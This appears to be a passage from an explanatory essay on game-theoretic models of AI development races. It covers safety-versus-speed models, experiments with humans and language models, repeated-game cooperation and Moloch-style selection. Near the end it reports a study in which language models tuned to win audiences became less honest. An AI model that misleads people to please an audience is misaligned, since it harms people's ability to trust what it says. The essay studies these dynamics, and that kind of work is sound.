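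Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races, but the examples match the results only loosely. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts with evidence. But after discovering its mistake, the United States expanded its force to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up.

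Sharing what you have learned with rivals is different from telling them how far ahead you are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs and finds that publishing every discovery immediately eliminates the race, because no lab can then get ahead. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because it comes with a delay, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read it too.

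### One careful team among several

Now suppose that one of the five teams in the earlier example is a well-meaning actor. The teams know nothing about anyone's capability, all five choose *s* = 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. The well-meaning team then switches to complete safety while the others stay at 0.4. Its score falls by 0.6, so it wins only if its capability is more than 0.6 above that of every rival. The probability of this is

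(1 − 0.6/2)⁵/5 ≈ 0.034

so its chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. One of the others wins the remaining 96.6 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in 60 per cent of those cases, so the overall risk is still about 58 per cent. The team has given up five-sixths of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by two percentage points.

Even a team that cares only about preventing disaster shouldn't choose complete safety here. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so it has to weigh safety against its chance of winning. It does best with a safety level of about 0.73, which gives it an 8 per cent chance of winning and lowers the risk only very slightly, to about 57.3 per cent.

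With two teams and μ = 1, a lone careful team does more good. It lowers the risk from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent, though its own chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

All these figures assume that the other teams don't react. If they learn of the commitment to complete safety and believe it, each sees that it is more likely to win and so has more to lose from its own carelessness. In the five-team race, the other four then raise their safety from 0.4 to about 0.48, and the risk falls to about 50 per cent, with most of the reduction coming from their response.

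With two teams, the response is much larger. The rival's best reply to complete safety is a safety level of about 0.82, and the risk falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. The careful team now wins only a third of the time, but its AI is certain to work when it wins, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. In a game of chicken, a promise to be careful invites the rival to race, but here it lets the rival be more careful too, because the rival can be fairly safe and still probably win. The careful team benefits only if its rival believes the promise, and in the five-team race it is worse off even when its rivals believe it.

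A lone team's influence also depends on where the danger comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work is dangerous too, such as research on a pathogen that could escape from any laboratory studying it. Suppose both teams' precautions count equally, whoever wins. In the two-team race, each team then chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because its rival's precautions now protect it too, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. But if one team alone moves to complete safety, the risk falls to 37.5 per cent, even if its rival changes nothing and wins. A company acting alone can therefore achieve much more when it fears an accident in its own laboratory than when it fears only the winner's finished product.

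Gan's model is closer to this second kind of race, because every lab adds to the danger. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When all three use half, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab cuts its share to the level that would be best for the three together, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule holding all three labs to that level would lower the risk to 6 per cent, so the lone lab achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would.

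Most of that effect comes directly from the lab's own restraint. By Gan's formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had not slowed. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize for leading the market is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. The example lies exactly on the boundary, where a small cut by one lab does not change its rivals' speed.

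A well-meaning actor may also lower its own standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared states that differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. When a state that fears disaster faces a less fearful rival, it chooses less safety than it would against a rival like itself. The researchers suggest that democracies fear disaster more, but their result is only about the level of fear, whatever the type of government.

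### People in a race

Few experiments have tested whether people cut corners as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers played rival companies online. In each round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points every round, and Unsafe earned more than Safe whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

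Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

A single round is a deadlock, but over a whole race the setback means that both players do better if both choose Safe than if both choose Unsafe, provided the maximum risk, *p*, is above about 13 per cent. For players who stick to one choice throughout, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma until *p* reaches about 51 per cent, and a stag hunt from there to about 92 per cent. The 10 per cent group was therefore in a deadlock and the other two groups were in stag hunts. But players could also change their choice during the race. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead for the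 rest of the race and take the whole prize at little risk. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium even at 90 per cent, where the stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the other player's last move.

The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The experimenters had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its members were mostly South African, unlike those of the 60 per cent group, so the difference between the two groups may not be due to the risk alone. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

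The other player's behaviour was a much better predictor. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had just done so. Well-meaning players in a stag hunt would behave this way, since they want to be safe only if the other player is, but so would players who simply feared losing.

The experiment is better evidence that people copy their rivals' risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless, which is the effect in the title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being *ahead* went with more Unsafe choices. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had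 failed.

Theory doesn't predict that every laggard takes risks either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up, if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is weak. The experiment could hardly test this, because the gap between two players changed by at most half a step per round, so nearly everyone who was behind could still hope to win.

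The players also risked only their own money. A setback cost the rival nothing and harmed no outsiders, whereas the models are about disasters that everyone shares. Someone who would gamble with £2 of their own might be more careful with other people's lives, or less careful if other people would suffer most of the harm.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, humans had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and its Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

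The models' choices also depended on different things. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like those of humans, depended mainly on the other player's last move, while GPT-5-nano's depended most on who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a strategy that also earns two players the highest combined payoff. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as humans, but no single feature of the game explained its choices well. Humans differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did, for most models.

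These numbers depend heavily on the prompt, so they are not good measures of how cautious each model is. When Pham and colleagues told models in the prompt how much risk their company's executive liked to take, going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game well. In a comprehension test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models, and it is unclear how well those would have done on the test.

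Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model shows the steady decline in safety that Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts as the number of players grows. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so this is a poor test of the formula.

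### From idealised races to real companies

The models show that rivalry can lower safety even when every team fears a disaster, but not how likely a disaster is. The 60 per cent risk in the five-team race follows from setting *e* to 1 and μ to 2, and nobody has measured either number for an AI company. Gan's figures look more realistic but also depend on assumptions. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and then set the strength of competition so that the model would produce that share. If the risk in a full-speed race is 25 per cent instead, a common rule still helps, lowering it to about 4 per cent, but there is much less risk to prevent.

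Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once. Companies can watch each other and change speed, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Unlike the players in the experiment, they can also talk to each other, and they answer to customers, courts and regulators. Some of this could make them more careful than the models predict. But a company's managers may have far more at stake than £2, and the harm from their mistakes may fall mostly on other people.

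For a careful company, the most important assumption may be that safety always slows development, and at a fixed rate. Some precautions slow it very little, and some even help to sell the product, since customers want AI systems that follow their instructions. If precautions slowed the five teams only 40 per cent as much, this would have the same effect as raising μ from 2 to 5, and all five would choose complete safety without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. In Gan's model, however, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster. In most of the cases Gan tried, this cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk, so most of the reduction remained.

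## When rivals hold back without an agreement

Rivals that meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma have no selfish reason to cooperate. If they expect to meet again, each can reward the other for cooperating and punish it for defecting. Two selfish companies might therefore both act cautiously for years without a treaty, a regulator or any goodwill between them.

### How repetition makes restraint pay

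Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, in which T = 7, R = 5, P = 1.25 and S = −2. After each round, they play another with probability δ. (δ can also reflect impatience. A developer that is sure to play again but values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's has a δ of 0.9.) Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player is careful until the other races, and then races in every later round.

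If both stay careful, each can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A developer that races gets T once and P in every round after that, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a developer gains in the round it cheats. The denominator is how much less it gets in a round of punishment than in the round it cheated. In the example, the threshold is 2/5.75, or about 0.35. At that δ, the game lasts about one and a half rounds on average, so the developers don't need to expect many rounds together.

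Rivals have a reason to hold back without an agreement only if they are unsure which round will be the last. If both know, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, because no punishment can follow. Then they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is only one possible result. If each developer expects the other to race in every round, racing is still the best reply. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data on 2,415 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in 15 sets of experiments. By their seventh game, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round if δ was below the threshold, and 49 per cent if it was above. The threshold therefore predicts failure to cooperate better than it predicts cooperation.

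One reason is that the formula leaves out S, the payoff to a player who cooperates alone. S doesn't matter to a developer that is certain its rival is playing grim trigger, but it matters a great deal to one that isn't. If the rival is equally likely to be playing grim trigger or to race in every round, grim trigger is the better choice only if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

This raises the threshold in the example from 0.35 to 0.58. If S were −10 instead of −2, the threshold would be 0.78. In one of the experiments, hardly anyone cooperated, even though δ was 0.75 and the simpler formula gives a threshold of only 0.5. A lone cooperator in that experiment lost eight times as much as joint cooperation would have gained.

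Players also had to learn how much the future mattered. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round (δ) from about 0.1 to 0.9 would raise cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. Companies racing to build a decisive technology may get only one game, with no earlier ones to learn from.

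### Tit for tat

Grim trigger never cooperates again after a rival defects, so it is a poor guide for rivals who sometimes make mistakes. The most famous search for a better strategy is a pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. For the first, he invited experts to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The second tournament had 63 programs and games of unknown length, and tit for tat won again even though the entrants knew the first tournament's results.

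Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is easy to understand. He found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers on both sides often held their fire. They could easily have shelled the wagons that brought the enemy's rations, but the enemy would then have shelled theirs. This restraint worked because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Axelrod thought the United States and the Soviet Union might limit their arms in a similar way, without a treaty.

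Later researchers found that tit for tat owed much of its success to the programs it played against. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. But the programs cooperated with each other 75 per cent of the time, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 programs, tit for tat wasn't among the top 16. Most of the best programs had been developed through machine training. They cooperated with each other and seemed to exploit weaker opponents.

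Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). They split its programs into three groups, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for every possible division. Tit for tat won only 11 per cent of these contests. The eight programs that never defected first together won 99.7 per cent, so the advice not to defect first is better supported than the advice to play tit for tat.

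Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. Over a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the accidents are. In the developers' game, this would lower the average payoff from 5 to about 2.8. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, tit for tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

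A generous version of tit for tat, which lets about a third of defections pass, can escape these cycles. But the generous player loses out if the other player is defecting on purpose. Axelrod advised the superpowers to respond quickly but in moderation, because a rival that gets away with small violations learns that it can gain from them. An AI company that suspects a rival of breaking an unspoken truce has to decide whether it is seeing a real acceleration or an ordinary product release. The worse its information, the more forgiving it should be, but being more forgiving also makes it easier to exploit.

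Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a single game. It won the tournaments by scoring fairly well with nearly every opponent. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs by how many opponents they had beaten, tit for tat came last. This makes it a poor strategy for a company or state that cares only about finishing first, though it can still suit a company that wants to make a good profit.

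### A cooperator among defectors

Axelrod also considered how cooperation could start in a population where everyone defects. A lone cooperator does badly there, because nobody cooperates in return. But a small cluster of players who cooperate with each other, and stop cooperating with anyone who defects, can do better than the defectors around them.

The cluster can be small. Suppose δ is 0.9 in the developers' game and nearly everyone races in every round, averaging 1.25 per round. A newcomer who plays tit for tat loses 2 in the first round against one of these defectors and gets 1.25 in each later round, an average of about 0.93. With another newcomer, it gets 5 per round. Newcomers do better than the defectors if at least 8 per cent of their games are with each other. If they cooperated unconditionally, they would lose 2 in every round with a defector and would need to play at least 46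 per cent of their games with each other.

This result is less encouraging for a technology race than it looks. Axelrod's players meet in pairs, so they can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, and the defector gains nothing when two cooperators help each other. AI companies are all in the same race. If two of them slow down together, a third gains on both. If they speed up again to punish it, they increase the danger for themselves and everyone else. A cluster of careful companies can still exchange benefits they can withhold from others, such as access to each other's safety research, but they can't stop a rival from benefiting when they slow down.

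### What a decisive technology changes

A technology that gives its first owner a lasting advantage weakens each part of the argument for cooperation through repetition.

If the developers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the current round will settle the race and end the game, δ is at most 0.3, below the threshold of 0.35. Restraint that had been stable for years could therefore collapse as the technology came within reach, when restraint would be most valuable.

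Rivals may also notice too late. Suppose that a developer can race for *k* rounds before its rival finds out and retaliates. The condition for cooperation then becomes

δ*ᵏ* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If a round lasts a month and detection takes a year, δ has to be at least 0.92 instead of 0.35. Axelrod concluded that arms control can be stable only if each side detects violations before they add up to an advantage that retaliation can't cancel.

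A rival can't always cancel a developer's lead by racing. If a developer that has cheated stays ahead, and so gets 4 per round instead of 1.25 after its rival starts racing, the required δ rises to 0.67. If the lead is worth 5 or more per round, the developer does at least as well under punishment as under cooperation, so punishment can't deter it however many rounds follow.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how slow detection and distrust affect two firms that can each stop permanently. It opens with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. Both favoured a pause if all their competitors paused too, but Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In the model, the firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone.

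If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a point that neither will pass. Once one firm has stopped there, the other prefers to stop too, so the firms don't keep racing until disaster strikes. They may still take more risk than a monopolist would, because this point can lie beyond the one at which a monopolist would have stopped.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, a firm that stops first falls too far behind before its rival responds, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. Distrust can be even more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each like to stop immediately, as long as the other does, but suspect that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when neither firm is a fanatic. At moderate levels of suspicion, somewhat faster detection can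 make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately is an equilibrium again.

### When two firms choose to pace themselves

Firms that can slow down and speed up again have more ways to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two such firms. Each can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Pausing then doesn't remove the danger at once, because the risky systems already exist.

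Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits in proportion to

exp(αA − βB)

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. For example, suppose α is 0.10 a year, β is 0.06 a year, and safety research advances at half of racing speed, so *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 4 per cent a year.

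Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, but then waits for its rival or for safety research. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance at speed *g* and run no risk.

It is easiest to compare the two if the risk is a constant λ per year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. Starting from a tie at the edge of safety, and measured in years of current profit, the two patterns are worth

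Pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

Racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02. Racing adds 2 percentage points to the annual growth of profits, so it isn't worthwhile if the risk of losing them all is more than 2 per cent a year. If the risk rises as capabilities pull ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, λ-eff, which is the constant risk that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising risk.

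But even when joint pacing is better for both firms, it may not be the only equilibrium. A second cutoff is at (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.05 in the example.

| λ-eff per year | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Race, but not pace permanently |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Race or pace |
| Above 0.05 | Pace, but not always race |

The upper cutoff is the level of risk above which a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research gives up 5 percentage points of growth, because it loses the full benefit of its own progress while its rival advances anyway. In return, it avoids all risk until the rival catches up. If the risk is above 5 per cent a year, slowing down for a while is worth the lost growth, so racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

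Between the cutoffs, the firms are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt. Both do better if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will loses about 1.5 per cent of what it would have made by racing. A well-meaning leader might gladly accept that loss, but the reduction in risk would last only until the rival caught up.

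The firms can also enforce pacing with a grim trigger, in which both pace until one of them races, and then both race permanently. This threat is credible only if the risk is low enough that a firm would rather punish its rival by racing than hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat can sustain permanent pacing if the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing.

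Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because it narrows the difference in speed between pacing and racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.025. This is more hopeful than Gan's result that labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the risk starts at zero and grows steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

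Under the pacing profile, firms that start too far ahead of safety research don't pause at all. Pausing means going without growth while the existing systems remain dangerous, so both firms prefer to race if the pause would take too long. With a risk of 3 per cent a year and profits discounted at 10 per cent, the firms in the example pause only if safety research can catch up within about 2.6 years. If everyone accepts that the danger is real only once the gap is large, self-interest may no longer be enough to make the firms close it.

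### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. Real AI companies know what their rivals have released, but often not what those rivals are running internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival sees the capability only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)L before the rival can find out. If both then race at full speed, the firm keeps that lead, so the punishment can't take back what it gained by cheating. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and a constant risk, their formula gives these limits for the worked example:

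| Risk per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |

Below 2 per cent, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and above 5 per cent they can however long the lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. A firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators follow its work, because its rival then has less reason to fear a hidden lead.

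The model probably understates the problem, because in it a capability has no effect on profits or risk until the firm deploys it. A real company could use an unreleased AI model to speed up its research, and its hidden lead would then grow instead of staying fixed. An unreleased AI model could also cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

Other simplifications make pacing look easier than it may be. There are only two firms, so each has one rival to watch and knows whom to punish. Both firms also know the risk and agree about it. In reality, one complacent firm could be enough to prevent pacing.

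The firms also care only about profit, so the cutoffs mark the risk at which pacing becomes more profitable than racing, which can be far from the risk at which pacing would be good for everyone else. In the example, the two firms race when the risk is 1.9 per cent a year, which amounts to about a 32 per cent chance of a disaster within 20 years. If their profits responded more strongly to progress, so that α − β was 0.5 instead of 0.04, pacing would be more profitable only at a risk of at least 25 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of the harm to society into account. Well-meaning firms would therefore hold back at lower risks, provided they stayed in business long enough for their choices to matter.

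## Whether competition weeds out good actors

A careful company can lose its influence even if its managers never feel tempted to race. If its precautions slow its growth, careless rivals will outgrow it, and in time its good conduct will affect only a small part of the industry. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, where the bad outcome comes from people's choices, this kind of competition can produce a bad outcome even if nobody changes how they behave, because the careless come to control more of the world.

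### The argument from selection

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander imagines rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They breed until food runs short. A group of rats that gives up art to look for food then has more surviving young than the rest, and after some generations no rat makes art. Rats that limited their eating to save the island's supply of nuts would die out in the same way. Alexander thinks this can happen wherever competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, they have lost what they valued and no longer have an advantage over each other.

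Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but eliminates every kind of being that people care about.

The argument has four premises:

- Actors differ in how much growth they will give up for the sake of other things.
- The differences last, because successors inherit them or others imitate them.
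- Good values cost growth or reduce the chance of survival.
- Selection is strong enough, and lasts long enough, to change who holds power.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, sees such a pattern in the history of technology. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he argues that a new technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. Japan had deliberately limited its technology for centuries when an American fleet of steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years, a new government was hurrying to catch up. Dafoe points out that farming also spread, even though the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after people adopted it.

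Competition ended Japan's policy, but the country survived by imitating its rivals. A careful company could similarly keep its name and staff while dropping its precautions. Japan had held back from many technologies, which set it back far more than a few months of extra testing would set back an AI company. The example shows that restraint can be ruinous if the gap with rivals grows large enough, but not that every careful actor faces such a gap.

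Dafoe warns that people who resist these pressures may find that the system counteracts their efforts just as strongly. For example, if one company leaves a market, its rivals can hire its staff and serve its customers. But he doesn't think the outcome is fixed, and argues that people have some influence over how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first.

### How fast the careful lose ground

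Suppose careful actors hold 90 per cent of the world's resources and grow by 20 per cent per period, while careless ones hold 10 per cent and grow by 25 per cent. The careful start with nine times as much, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.20/1.25 each period. The two shares are equal after

ln 9 / ln(1.25/1.20) ≈ 54 periods.

If the careless grow by 80 per cent instead, it takes between five and six periods.

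| Growth of the careless per period | Periods until shares are equal | Share of the careful after five periods |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 265 | 90% |
| 25% | 54 | 88% |
| 40% | 14 | 81% |
| 80% | 5.4 | 54% |

If a period is a year and rivals will settle the race for a decisive technology within five years, a growth gap of 5 percentage points hardly matters. Selection then threatens careful companies only if being careful greatly reduces their growth. Alexander and Bostrom were more concerned with competition over many generations, over which even a small gap can become important.

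A falling share also isn't always a loss. After 54 periods of 20 per cent growth, the careful actors in the example are nearly 19,000 times as rich as at the start. Someone who wants only to live well might not mind that others have grown faster, but a state whose neighbour could invade it has to care, because its safety depends on relative strength.

Careless actors can also do great harm long before they catch up. If one accident could harm everyone, 10 per cent of the resources may be enough for them to cause it. Global coordination may therefore be necessary even if careless actors never increase their share.

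The pressure to adopt new technology also varies over time. Research summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states and competition between them is stronger. Changes in the spread of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which suggests that rivalry was a cause. The finding concerns how fast countries adopt technology, not how carefully they use it, but it weakens the assumption that a gap in growth will stay the same for 54 periods.

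### Whether careless actors stay careless

Rats inherit much of their behaviour, but a company can change its behaviour after getting a new chief executive, a new owner or a frightening accident report. Suppose that such changes move 2 per cent of the careless actors' resources to careful actors in each period. If careful actors grow by 20 per cent per period and careless ones by 25 per cent, the careful actors' share falls towards 50 per cent and levels off, because the transfers then make up for their slower growth. If the careless actors grow by 80 per cent instead, the careful actors' share levels off at about 6 per cent.

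Companies can also copy each other's good behaviour. Anthropic hopes this will happen in safety and calls it a "race to the top". Scientists can raise the standards of their field without everyone switching at once by praising colleagues who use stricter methods than usual.

But values can also drift the other way. In a talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes that people who pursue growth as a means to something else may come to value it for its own sake. If this change helps them grow, selection will favour it. For example, a founder who first wanted money to make AI safe might later just want the company to be large.

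### What care costs

Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Each can reduce what a good actor loses by being good, but he expects new technology to weaken the first three.

Alexander compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat. A monopoly is in a similar position, because it can pay for a large safety team without going bankrupt. Economists and management writers call these spare resources slack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that reasoning like Alexander's can lead to very gloomy conclusions about how the world must always work. Slack is one reason to doubt those conclusions, since an actor that isn't close to bankruptcy can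 keep some of its values.

Even a company with slack may grow more slowly than a rival if it spends 5 per cent of its capital each year on safety while the rival invests the same amount in new products. Spending on safety does not slow growth if the money would otherwise have gone to shareholders, or if the company already has more money than it can usefully invest. Frontier AI companies have profitable uses for almost all the computing power they can get, so whatever they spend on safety research probably slows them down.

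Treating people well can be profitable when a company needs them as customers or workers. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that would sacrifice anything for profit. It still has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, so competition forces it to serve both groups. But it would gain by using a pesticide that raises its yield and secretly makes its customers ill. If it buys robots to pick the coffee, it no longer has to please its workers. And it never had a reason to protect a rare bird living on its land, unless its customers or workers cared about the bird.

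AI companies have similar incentives. Engineers, for example, may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. But customers have much more reason to pay for a model that follows their instructions than for precautions against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. They also can't easily check whether a company has taken such precautions.

Competition for an audience can reduce honesty. In a 2025 paper discussed in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, Batu El and James Zou tuned language models to win over audiences in advertising, elections and social media, and the models became less honest. This is more like selection than a prisoner's dilemma, because tuning reinforced whatever the audience preferred, without anyone having to decide that the models should mislead people.

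A little goodwill among customers may be enough to protect a careful company from a small disadvantage. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. Suppose a company's yearly sales equal its capital, and its customers will pay 5 per cent more because they trust it. If it invests all the extra income, its growth rises by 5 percentage points. A company that would otherwise grow at 20 per cent could then keep up with a rival growing at 25 per cent, but the extra income would do little against one growing at 80 per cent.

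How good actors fare also depends on whether competitors need one strength or several, a question raised in *Moloch*, another reply to Alexander. If a company can win just by having the most capable AI model, it can sacrifice everything else to capability. If buyers also insist on safety, a company that neglects it loses the sale however capable its model is. But buyers can enforce this only for the kinds of safety they can observe.

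### Accidents and laws

Carelessness can also slow growth. If accidents destroy 4 per cent of careless actors' resources in each period, their growth falls from 25 to 20 per cent and they have no advantage over careful actors. If they would otherwise grow by 80 per cent, accidents have to destroy a third of their resources in each period to cancel the advantage.

Careless companies may also catch up before they have an accident. A careless company with a 5 per cent chance of ruin per period has about a 6 per cent chance of surviving the 54 periods it needs to catch up at the slower rate. At the faster rate it needs six periods, and has a 74 per cent chance of surviving them.

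Accidents favour careful actors only if careless actors suffer more damage. A disaster that destroys the same proportion of everyone's resources leaves each actor's share of the total unchanged, just as the shared loss cancelled out in Tan's model of two states deciding whether to deploy AGI. Selection is therefore good at removing a company whose chemical plant keeps burning down, but it can't remove one whose mistakes would ruin everyone.

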